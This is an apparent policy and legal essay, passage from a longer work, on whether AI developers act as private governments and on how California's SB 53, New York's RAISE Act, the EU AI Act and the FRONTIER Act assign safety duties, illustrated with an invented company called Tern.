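Anderson's definition fits AI companies' employees as well as it fits other employees. Managers tell them what to build and can dismiss them for refusing. Ferreras quotes an open letter in which AI workers complain that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing concerns except to the companies that may be ignoring those concerns. But many engineers can easily find another job, and California, where several large developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. People who label or clean training data often have fewer options. Many of them are contractors, and Singer (2017), in a review of Anderson's book, wonders whether the gig economy needs concepts other than the employer as a government. The forty volunteers who trained the water-plant model can ignore any instruction and stop working.

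Developers give users orders of a sort. A developer forbids certain uses of its model, watches for violations and closes the accounts of people who break the rules, usually without any outside appeal. The comparison with the grocer fits users better than employees, because users are customers. Stanger says that users have "no exit and no voice", since they cannot take the history and corrections that make a system useful to them to a rival. This seems too strong for most individuals, who would lose something by switching but could do it in an afternoon. Switching is harder for a business that has built a model into its software. When two of Anthropic's models became unavailable in June 2026, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and code systems for anything that relied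 on them.

One customer, the US military, objected to Anthropic's rules against using its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*, the Pentagon replied that a private company cannot dictate how the government uses technology in a security emergency. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* calls this a dispute about whether a company should have a de facto veto over state action. A supplier that can refuse the Pentagon plainly has power, but it's less clear that it governs the Pentagon, which responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk and shutting it out of new contracts.

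Safety laws exist mostly to protect bystanders, such as the people who drink the plant's water. The developer does not give these people orders or punish them for disobeying. Anderson's definition therefore does not cover them, and their complaint needs some other basis.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that one person dominates another when he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if he never does. A kind master still dominates his slaves because he could turn cruel tomorrow and answer to nobody. Similarly, the developer of the water-plant model could release it tomorrow, and people near the plant could do nothing about it. A promise to be careful would leave them just as dependent on the developer's goodwill.

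Pettit's account of domination fits AI developers imperfectly, though. He requires interference to be intentional, or at least something for which we can hold the person responsible. A reckless release might qualify, but an accident that the developer could not have foreseen would not. The capacity to hurt strangers is also very common. Every driver could hurt a pedestrian, but nobody thinks that drivers govern pedestrians. Pettit could answer that licences, speed limits and courts keep a driver's power from being arbitrary. That answer is plausible, but it means that the remedy for domination is an outside check on the dangerous decision. For an AI model, the check would have to bind whoever can make that decision, as a rule based on control already does.

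Bystanders can also complain more simply that someone is exposing them to a serious risk without their consent. They could make the same complaint about a chemical factory, and equally about the listed company and the forty volunteers, although only the company governs anybody in Anderson's sense.

### What a private government would owe

Even if the argument succeeds and an AI developer is a kind of government, a legislator would still need to know what the developer owes the people it governs. They might deserve a say in its decisions, an explanation of them, or protection from harm, and these would require different laws.

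Anderson, Dahl and Ferreras argue most directly that workers should have a say in how their companies are run. Ferreras expects this to make AI safer too, because employees know about risks early and have ethical concerns that investors may not share. This could be true, but employees who own shares in a company also gain when it releases products quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. A veto would give workers some control over safety decisions, but it would not be clear in advance how they would use it.

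It is harder to give bystanders a say inside a company, because nobody knows in advance who they are. Stanger describes how Taiwan consulted the public about fake investment advertisements in 2024. The government used a text-message lottery to recruit 447 representative citizens, who deliberated online. Many at first favoured compulsory transparency about algorithms, but support fell by 27.5 points after they considered the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed a duty on platforms to detect and label AI-generated content, and within months the legislature drew on the results in a new law. The citizens had their say through the state, which then imposed the duties on companies through ordinary legislation.

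The case for explanations is stronger. If a government is private because it treats its decisions as nobody else's business, publishing them is an obvious remedy. The law could require a developer to publish its safety rules, test results and reasons for releasing a model, and to report accidents. Such duties make up much of what AI safety laws require, and the private-government argument gives a reason for them that doesn't depend on proving that disclosure reduces risk. Stanger warns against leaving this to the companies. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its content decisions, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. She argues that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. The same worry applies to the voluntary accord that six technology companies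 signed with the White House in 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, under the accord, the companies will hire their own external auditors and have committees of their own boards review their compliance.

The argument does not imply a duty to test or withhold a model. A developer could give all its workers, users and neighbours a vote and they could still choose to release the water-plant model, while a developer run by a tyrant could test every model thoroughly and withhold the dangerous ones. Stanger recognises this gap when she says that a system could pass every test for deception and bioweapons and still leave the public with no exit and no voice.

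Actual governments do not always owe people safety either. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), officials had received repeated reports that a father was beating his small son but left the boy with him until the beatings caused permanent brain damage. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution gave the boy no general right to the state's protection from private violence. European human rights law is more demanding. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip because the authorities had known of the danger and failed to act. A law that made developers owe people "what governments owe" would therefore impose quite different duties under US constitutional law and European human rights law.

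Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems have become centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and enterprises. They don't claim that these systems are legal persons, and an AI system cannot pay a fine. Even if some AI systems do hold such power, a person or company would still have to bear any safety duty.

### When the state decides on a release

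Some of the power that Stanger objected to in April had moved to the US government by the summer. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was highly capable at finding and exploiting software flaws and had limited distribution, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for the general public. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. National Law Review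 describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

As Anthropic understood it, the reason was that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on future releases.

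Officials also intervened without issuing an order. They asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and would approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. By July, two people familiar with the matter were telling CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies got access to new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation, asserted that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

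These decisions fit Anderson's definition well. She treats "private" as relative to the people governed, so a tyrannical state is also a private government, as *Guest Elizabeth Anderson on Private Government (Part One)* explains. The United States is not a tyranny, but officials gave an order, backed it with the force of law and kept most of their reasons to themselves. Stanger says the resulting review process is as opaque as the decisions it reviews. An executive order of 2 June set up a scheme that lets the government see new models before release. Fried describes this access as compulsory, whereas Stanger and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describe the scheme as voluntary. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, so outsiders can't easily check the details.

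Unlike a company, a government has elections, courts and public law behind it, but each was a weaker check in June than one might expect. Voters can remove a president only every four years, and they vote on many issues at once. Most of the foreigners the order targeted had no vote. Fried reports that a French advisory council described the suspension as a "kill switch" that had finally materialised.

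Courts can overrule officials. A federal judge in San Francisco did so in March, when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's treatment of it, although in April an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the supply-chain designation. Export controls are harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the statute that ordinarily governs court review of agency actions, so a company must usually find another ground, such as a constitutional right.

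Public law normally requires officials to act within powers that a legislature has given them, and often to follow published rules and give reasons. Anthropic complained on these grounds, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process with a technical basis. In October it told California's governor that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model if a review finds it poses a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The company has an obvious interest in a process that gives it a hearing. But ARI, which wants much stricter regulation than the accord provides, also proposes that an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to go to court within three days to keep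 its June order in force.

None of this settles who owes a safety duty after the state has intervened, because officials and developers can each control part of the same release.

| What officials do | What the developer still controls | Duties that would follow control |
|---|---|---|
| Block a release | Security of the weights and use inside the company | The developer secures and monitors the model; officials justify the block |
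| Approve a release | Whether to release, which safeguards to add, when to withdraw | The developer keeps all its duties; officials answer for their review |
| Choose the customers | Safeguards and monitoring | Officials vet the customers; the developer watches how they use the model |
| Keep a model from outside testers | Its own tests and the timing of release | The developer finds other testers or waits; officials justify the delay |
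| Compel the developer to remove a safeguard | Little except warnings and legal challenges | Officials assess the risk and answer for it; the developer tells them what it knows |

Official approval should not release the developer from its duties. Lutnick's department approved Fable 5, but Anthropic could still have kept it switched off. Government requests are harder to classify. OpenAI could in theory have refused to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but the government had just forced a competitor to shut down two models, so the request may in practice have worked like an order. Since control can come from practice as well as from law, a regulator would have to consider what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

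Officials can also make a model less safe. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until it had made sure the American systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch in June. If a developer released a model without the institute's tests because of such a request, and a flaw the tests would have caught led to an accident, both the developer and the officials would have contributed to it.

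An injured person would find it much easier to sue the developer than the government. American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence but exempts decisions that involve policy judgment. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that exemption to the agency that had certified the safety of a Boeing 707 on which a fire later killed most of the people aboard. Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, it allowed a claim over a polio vaccine to proceed because officials had allegedly broken a specific rule by licensing the vaccine without first receiving the required test data. Officials who approve AI models under a voluntary framework probably have no such rule to break, so a claim over an approval that went wrong would resemble *Varig* more than *Berkovitz*.

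## Whom current AI safety laws cover

Because American courts are unlikely to treat an AI developer as a government, its safety duties have to come from legislation. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act covers such models too. Each law has a coverage clause, a set of definitions that determines who owes its duties. Besides the conspicuous numerical thresholds, a single noun or verb in these definitions can determine whether a group of forty volunteers has any duties under the law.

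Four questions are enough to read most of these clauses:

1. Which bodies count as a "person", or whatever word the law uses for those it can bind?
2. Which act triggers the duty: starting to train a model, finishing it or releasing it?
3. How does the law measure size?
4. Does the law put duties on those who control the developer, or does it only count them when it measures the developer's size?

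The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and report on dangers from using their models internally.

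### Which bodies count as a person

SB 53 does not define "person". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* paraphrases the word as "entities", a natural assumption that leaves open how the act treats individuals and informal groups. The act requires a way for a "natural person" to contact the developer, and the adjective would be unnecessary if every person were human. It also defines an affiliate as a person that controls, or is controlled by, another. The word therefore almost certainly covers both companies and individuals, but it is harder to say whether it covers a group without a legal form.

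SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, defined a person to include "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Under that definition, the forty volunteers could together have counted as one developer if their model was large enough. The same words now appear in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A lawyer for a volunteer group would have only a weak argument that California left groups out of SB 53 on purpose, because the earlier bill, SB 1047, never became law and SB 53 did much more than trim it. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency.

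No general definition clearly fills the gap. SB 53's duties on developers sit in the state's Business and Professions Code. The code's general provisions, as reproduced in Justia's *California Business and Professions Code* (2009), define "county" and "oath" but not "person", although anyone relying on this should check the current edition. The definitions elsewhere in California law have limited reach:

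- The code's chapter on unfair competition includes associations and "other organizations of persons", as Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 17201* shows, but only for that chapter.
- The Corporations Code has a general definition that mentions only corporations and natural persons, according to *Multifarious Meanings of "Person"* (2017). It applies to that code alone.
- The Labor Code, where SB 53 placed its protections for whistleblowers, has a general definition that includes associations. But those protections borrow the term "frontier developer" from the Business and Professions Code, which leads back to the undefined word.

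A court would therefore have to work from context. Under the code's general rules, the singular includes the plural, so "a person who has trained" a model can mean several persons who trained it together. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally. These rules make a reasonable case for covering an unincorporated group, but they leave open whether the duty would fall on the group or on its members. New York's wording avoids part of that problem because it treats the group itself as a person.

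The EU AI Act defines a "provider" as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or "other body" that does certain things with a model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add that when a consortium releases a model, the provider will usually be its coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the Illinois framework as inspired by California's. But Illinois may still treat a volunteer group or a parent company differently. New York copied most of California's definitions nearly word for word, yet its law is clearer about volunteers, so anyone applying SB 315 needs to answer the four questions from its own text.

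### Which act triggers the duty

In California and New York, a person becomes a frontier developer by training a model with enough compute, or by starting to train one with the intention of using that much. In the EU, a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model later, when it places a model it has developed, or had developed, on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether free or paid. SB 1047 would have applied earliest, requiring a developer to have a safety plan and a means of shutting the model down before training began.

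The difference matters most for a model that its developer never releases. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only for its own research would be a frontier developer under California law from the start of training. It would generally not be a provider under the EU act, because the act does not apply to research and development on a model before it reaches the market.

The laws also differ in geographic reach. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that SB 53 is not explicitly limited to developers based in California, whereas New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The EU act covers providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are established.

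Duties that depend on who trained a model may not apply to whoever later controls it. For example, a laboratory might train a model and sell the weights to a sister company, which then deploys it. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report before deploying a new model, but the sister company did not train the model and may not be a frontier developer. A regulator could argue that the laboratory deployed the model by selling the weights, since the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. However, it is unclear whether a sister company is a third party.

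The most direct way to apply SB 53's duties to a controlling company is through the word "initiated." If a parent company orders its subsidiary to begin a training run, the parent has arguably initiated the training, which would make it a frontier developer itself. But a parent that only overruled a later safety test would not be covered on this basis, because it did not initiate the training.

### How the laws measure size

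The compute threshold is partly a test of money. As a rough illustration, take a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours, at a cost of $139 million. If the forty volunteers spent $50,000 each, their $2 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2 per cent of the threshold. However dangerous their water-plant model was, it would fall outside both the California and the New York law, and no reading of "person" could bring it in.

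In its first years, California's SB 1047 would have covered a model above its compute threshold only if training also cost more than $100 million, whatever the developer's revenue. The EU AI Act's coverage doesn't depend on revenue either. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings the heaviest duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute.

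California and New York use compute to decide who is a frontier developer and revenue to decide who is a large one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states use the same thresholds. Late amendments to California's SB 53 raised the revenue figure and removed a requirement for independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. According to the act's findings, it spares smaller developers to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and the state may then need another law.

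SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but not their compute. If one subsidiary begins training a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and a sister company finishes it with another 5 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10²⁶ itself. In New York the two companies would probably count as a group acting in concert and therefore as one person. California would have to show that one of them, or their parent, started the training and intended to use the whole amount.

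The same gap limits who becomes a developer by modifying someone else's model, because the modifier must have used enough compute of its own.

### Counting controllers without binding them

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. This can cover a parent company, a charity that appoints the board, or an individual with a majority of the votes. The wording closely follows American securities rules, but those rules also define control, as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, contract or otherwise. SB 53 does not adopt that definition or supply another, so a dispute over whose revenue to count could run into the same difficulty Means had in finding out who controlled a company.

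The act counts affiliates' income when determining a developer's duties, but it places no duties on the affiliates themselves. The developer that trained the model must write a plan, assess risks and report incidents, and only large developers face civil penalties. If the charity's trustees tell the company's directors to skip the safety tests, the charity has no duty under the act to run them, even though its income helps determine whether the company had to promise any tests.

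Oddly, the legislature looked past a company's legal form to who controls it when measuring size, but relied on legal form when assigning duties. This has a practical justification, since a group's resources affect what its subsidiary can afford, and a single named developer is easier to deal with than everyone who might influence it. But that justification holds only if the developer can make its controllers cooperate, which a subsidiary usually can't.

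New York follows the same approach but also requires a large developer to disclose its main owners when it registers with the state. A private company must list holders of at least 5 per cent, and a listed company only holders of at least 50 per cent. The list would help officials find a controlling shareholder, but it could omit a trust that elects the board while owning little of the company.

SB 1047 went a little further. It would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, and if that structure would otherwise frustrate a penalty or court order. This would have covered a parent that set up an empty subsidiary to train a dangerous model, but not one that gave bad instructions to an ordinary subsidiary.

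The EU act can bind a parent company as a provider. If a subsidiary trains a model and the parent places it on the market under the parent's own name, the parent is the provider because it had the model developed. If the parent lets the subsidiary use the subsidiary's own brand, the parent would not become a provider merely by controlling the subsidiary.

The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary" or stands in a corresponding relationship to it. Read literally, this definition excludes a parent that owns its subsidiary outright, with no company in between. The drafters cannot have wanted this, and a court might not apply the definition literally, but adding the word "directly" would remove the doubt.

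### A rich laboratory and a small subsidiary

Two hypothetical developers illustrate the effects of these choices. Each trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it under its own name in California, New York and the European Union.

The first is a laboratory that has raised $4 billion from investors, none of whom controls it. Over three years it has spent $2 billion on AI and earned $10 million. The second is a subsidiary with annual revenue of $5 million. Each year its parent's group earns $40 billion and spends $5 billion on AI.

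| Law or bill | Laboratory | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Basic duties | Full duties, because the group's revenue counts |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Basic duties | Full duties, because the group's revenue counts |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Full duties | Full duties |
| EU AI Act | Full duties for models with systemic risk | Full duties for models with systemic risk |
| FRONTIER Act (bill as introduced) | Basic duties | Heaviest duties, if the parent counts as an affiliate |

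The laboratory has the money to test its model thoroughly, but neither state requires it to write a plan for catastrophic risks. California requires it to publish which languages the model supports and how to contact the laboratory, but not an assessment of whether the model could help someone attack a water plant. Because the laboratory is not a large developer, SB 53 provides no civil penalty if it fails to report an accident.

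That result could change even if the model stayed the same. If an investor with $2 billion of revenue from other businesses bought control of the laboratory, the laboratory would become a large developer once a full year of that revenue counted under the law. If the investor put in the same money without gaining control, the laboratory's status would not change.

SB 53 does not define "gross revenues", so the term might include donations. American accounting rules treat gifts to a nonprofit as revenue, but treat money that investors pay for new shares as capital. A nonprofit laboratory that received $600 million in gifts last year might therefore count as large, while a company that raised $4 billion from investors does not. A court could avoid this result by deciding that the legislature meant income from sales, but the text does not require that reading. Under the accounting definition,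 two laboratories with equal resources might owe different duties because of their legal form, even though the act's definition of a developer doesn't mention legal form.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to measure resources more directly. To count as large, a developer and its affiliates must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the preceding 36 months. The laboratory easily meets the spending threshold but has too little revenue. If it earned another $45 million, it would become a large developer and would need a risk plan and a yearly outside audit. It would still not need the reviews by licensed independent organisations that the bill requires only for "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. The bill would therefore cover a heavily funded laboratory soon after it begins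 to sell something, but not one that plans to sell nothing until its technology is much more powerful.

The subsidiary has the opposite problem, because its duties reflect its parent's wealth but SB 53 gives the state a claim only against the subsidiary. A well-run group would pay for the compliance work. If the parent refused, the state would have to argue that the parent had initiated the training, or ask a court to treat the two companies as one.

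### Public bodies and government activity

The laws differ considerably in how they treat governments that build AI models. The EU act expressly includes public authorities and agencies among possible providers. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company runs them, and models developed solely for scientific research. Its main exclusions therefore depend on the system's purpose, so a public hospital isn't exempt merely because it is public.

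New York's definition refers to nongovernmental organisations, which suggests that it excludes state agencies. The RAISE Act also exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium, and exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI. The university exemption covers private universities such as Columbia as well as public ones. It would not cover a university in Massachusetts, even one that did the same research and released the same model in New York.

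SB 53 does not make clear whether it covers public bodies. The Business and Professions Code's definition of a person for pharmacies, which LegalFix's *CA Bus & Prof Code § 4035* (2019) reproduces, includes state agencies and political subdivisions, so the legislature knew how to include them. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning when it held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act. It held that the nonprofit bodies that ran charter schools were "persons" under the act.

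A court that followed *Wells* might well find that the University of California is not a "person" under SB 53. The same act creates a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, preferably within that university. If researchers there used the cluster to train a model above the threshold, the act might not require a report on it.

The definitions of "catastrophic risk" in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act exclude risk from the federal government's lawful activity. The developer is still covered but has less to assess. A company that trains a model for the Pentagon, for example, remains a frontier developer, but its plan need not address dangers from lawful military use. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a federal contract required a company to remove a safeguard, the state duty could therefore lapse without a federal duty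 replacing it.

### Changing the definitions

SB 53 requires a regular review of whom it covers. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, says the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to make any changes. The department is not required to review the definition of "affiliate".

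The act requires the department to consider the views of interested groups, comparable thresholds elsewhere, and three practical criteria. People should be able to tell whether the law will cover them before they train or release a model, coverage should be simple to determine, and outsiders should be able to verify it without relying on the developer. These three criteria are a useful test for any coverage clause, including one based on control.

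| Measure | Knowable in advance | Simple | Verifiable from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually, from an estimate before the run | Mostly, apart from disputes about what to count | Rarely, without records from the developer or its cloud company |
| Revenue with affiliates | Yes, since last year's figure decides | Only if it is clear who controls whom | Often for listed companies, seldom for private ones |
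| Spending on AI | Roughly, from budgets | Less so, because staff and computers serve several purposes | Seldom |
| Control over a safety decision | Yes for someone who makes the decision, less so for the holder of an unused veto | Depends on the developer's structure | Only with access to internal records |

The greatest weakness of a control test is that outsiders have difficulty verifying who has control, which supports the argument for legal form. But the existing measures are also hard to verify from outside. SB 53's affiliate clause already requires officials to find out who controls a company, which involves much of the difficulty of a control test, but the law doesn't use the result to assign duties. A legislator could keep compute and revenue as the conditions for coverage, so that officials check those first and investigate control only among the few developers that meet them.

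California was considering larger changes by late 2026. Ziosi lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how SB 53 works for years. In November a state report recommended compulsory standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A standard for every AI company would make the definition of a company matter much more than it does under today's thresholds. A shutdown order would also have to reach someone able to carry it out, which may not be the person who trained the model if they have since sold it.

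Congress had not replaced the state definitions. Keith (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), none of which is a statute.

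The FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published an outline that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

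The version introduced in July would also let officials raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. That makes sense if ordinary models keep growing and harmless developers begin to exceed the thresholds. But if better methods let a small laboratory build the water-plant model for a few million dollars, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover that laboratory.

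## How to establish who controls a safety decision

SB 53 counts a developer's affiliates without defining control, so California officials need a way to determine who has control even under existing law. The need would be much greater under a law that assigned duties by control. A workable method identifies the safety decisions, records who has power over each one, and only then applies a legal test to decide whose power counts as control.

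Tern, an invented company, sells access to some of its AI models and publishes the weights of others. A charitable foundation owns a special share that lets it appoint four of Tern's seven directors. Small investors own the ordinary shares and elect the other three, and the largest of them, a pension fund, has 4 per cent of the ordinary votes. A cloud company supplies the computers on which Tern trains its models and runs them for customers, and can cut off Tern's access to those computers if Tern breaks the cloud company's terms of use. The cloud company also holds 30 per cent of Tern's equity in non-voting shares.

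Tern's rulebook gives the board final authority over every decision. In practice, nine volunteers from outside the company vote on each release, and the board has followed every vote so far. Tern has now built a model that could help an untrained person shut down a water plant, and the volunteers have voted five to four to publish its weights.

### Listing the decisions

Seven kinds of decision cover most of what changes a model's risk: starting or scaling up training, using the model internally, releasing it, setting its safeguards, securing its weights, reporting incidents and withdrawing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly find that a developer's risks lie in how it trains, tests, stores and deploys its models.

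An official who looked only at releases would miss a developer's internal use of its models, which no customer sees. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine two such cases. In one, a developer uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. In the other, a developer has a capable model without secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model with it, and the two become dangerous when used together.

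For each decision, the official should record who can make it, who can veto it, who can reverse it, and who has the information and money to make it well. For Tern, the record might look like this:

| Decision | Who can make it | Who can veto it | Who can reverse it | Who has the information and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or scale up training | Chief executive | Board; cloud company, by cutting off computing | Chief executive, by stopping the run | Researchers know the plan; Tern pays |
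| Use the model internally | Head of research | Chief executive | Head of research, though not any harm already done | Researchers know the uses; Tern pays |
| Release the weights | Volunteers in practice, board on paper | Board, which has never done so | Nobody, once others have copies | Volunteers see the test results; Tern pays for the tests |
| Set safeguards | Engineers | Volunteers, by refusing a release | Engineers, but only on models Tern still runs | Engineers know the weaknesses; Tern pays |
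| Secure the weights | Head of security | Chief executive, by refusing the budget | Nobody, after a theft | Head of security and cloud company share the information; Tern pays |
| Report an incident | Tern's lawyer | Chief executive | Nobody, though Tern can correct a report | Engineers and cloud company see the logs; reporting costs little |
| Withdraw a model that Tern runs | Chief executive | Board | Board, by ordering a relaunch | Engineers see the problem; Tern loses the income |

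The official should also note what happens if nobody acts, because a model that is already serving customers keeps running until someone switches it off. The board can therefore keep a dangerous model in use by vetoing its withdrawal, even though its veto over releases can make people safer.

The record should also name whoever can change the procedure. Tern's board could abolish the volunteers' vote at any time, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it a distinct risk when a developer secretly dismantles an internal safeguard like this.

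The last column matters because the people who control a decision don't always have the means to make it well. If a proper test of the water-plant model costs $300,000 in computing, the volunteers can refuse to approve an untested model but cannot order the test. It would make sense to forbid them from approving a release without test results and to require Tern to pay for the tests.

### Formal, practical and joint control

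Tern's rulebook gives the board formal control over releases, but the volunteers have practical control because their decisions are the ones carried out. As long as the board agrees with them, the outcomes don't show which kind of control matters more. The difference would appear only if the board tried to overrule a vote, and even then the volunteers might make it back down by resigning in public.

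Control is joint when two or more people take part in the same decision. Each may need the others' consent, or each may make part of the decision, as when Tern's engineers choose the safeguards and the volunteers decide whether those safeguards are good enough for release.

If a statute used the word "control" without defining it, a court would have to guess which of these the legislature meant. Legislators and judges in other fields have had to make that choice, and four of their tests could be adapted to AI.

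### Who controls a bank

American law puts special duties on companies that control banks. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1841. Definitions*, a company controls another if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. It owns, controls or can vote at least 25 per cent of any class of the other company's voting shares.
2. It controls, in any manner, the election of a majority of the directors.
3. The Federal Reserve Board, which supervises these companies, determines after notice and an opportunity for a hearing that it exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies.

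An official can usually check the share and election conditions from a share register and a company's founding documents. Controlling influence requires a finding of fact, as the law firm Shearman & Sterling's *Federal Reserve Board Adopts Final Control Regulation* (2020) explains. Although the Board had just written detailed rules on controlling influence, the firm still expected that investors would need to consult the Board's staff.

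Those rules work through presumptions that a company can rebut. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 225.32 Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021) presumes control when one company holds a third of another's total equity, whether or not that equity carries votes. A smaller voting stake can also trigger a presumption if the investor has other ties to the company, and the larger the stake, the weaker those ties can be. For example, an investor with 5 per cent of a class of voting shares is presumed to have control if its dealings with the company generate 10 per cent of the company's annual revenue or expenses. For an investor with 15 per cent, dealings worth 2 per cent are enough. The Federal Reserve includes non-voting equity because it regards the overall size of an investment as an important sign of influence, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Final Rule Provides a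 Clearer Path for Investors*.

The foundation controls Tern under this test because it owns an entire class of voting shares and appoints most of the board. The rules presume that the cloud company does not control Tern. Its 30 per cent of the equity is just short of a third, and because it has no votes, its importance as a supplier doesn't trigger the presumptions about business ties. If it bought another 4 per cent of the equity, the presumption would reverse, although its power over the computers would not change.

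The Board can consider facts beyond the presumptions. It also presumes control where an agreement lets one company direct another's core business decisions. If the cloud company dictated which models Tern trained by threatening a cut-off, that presumption might apply.

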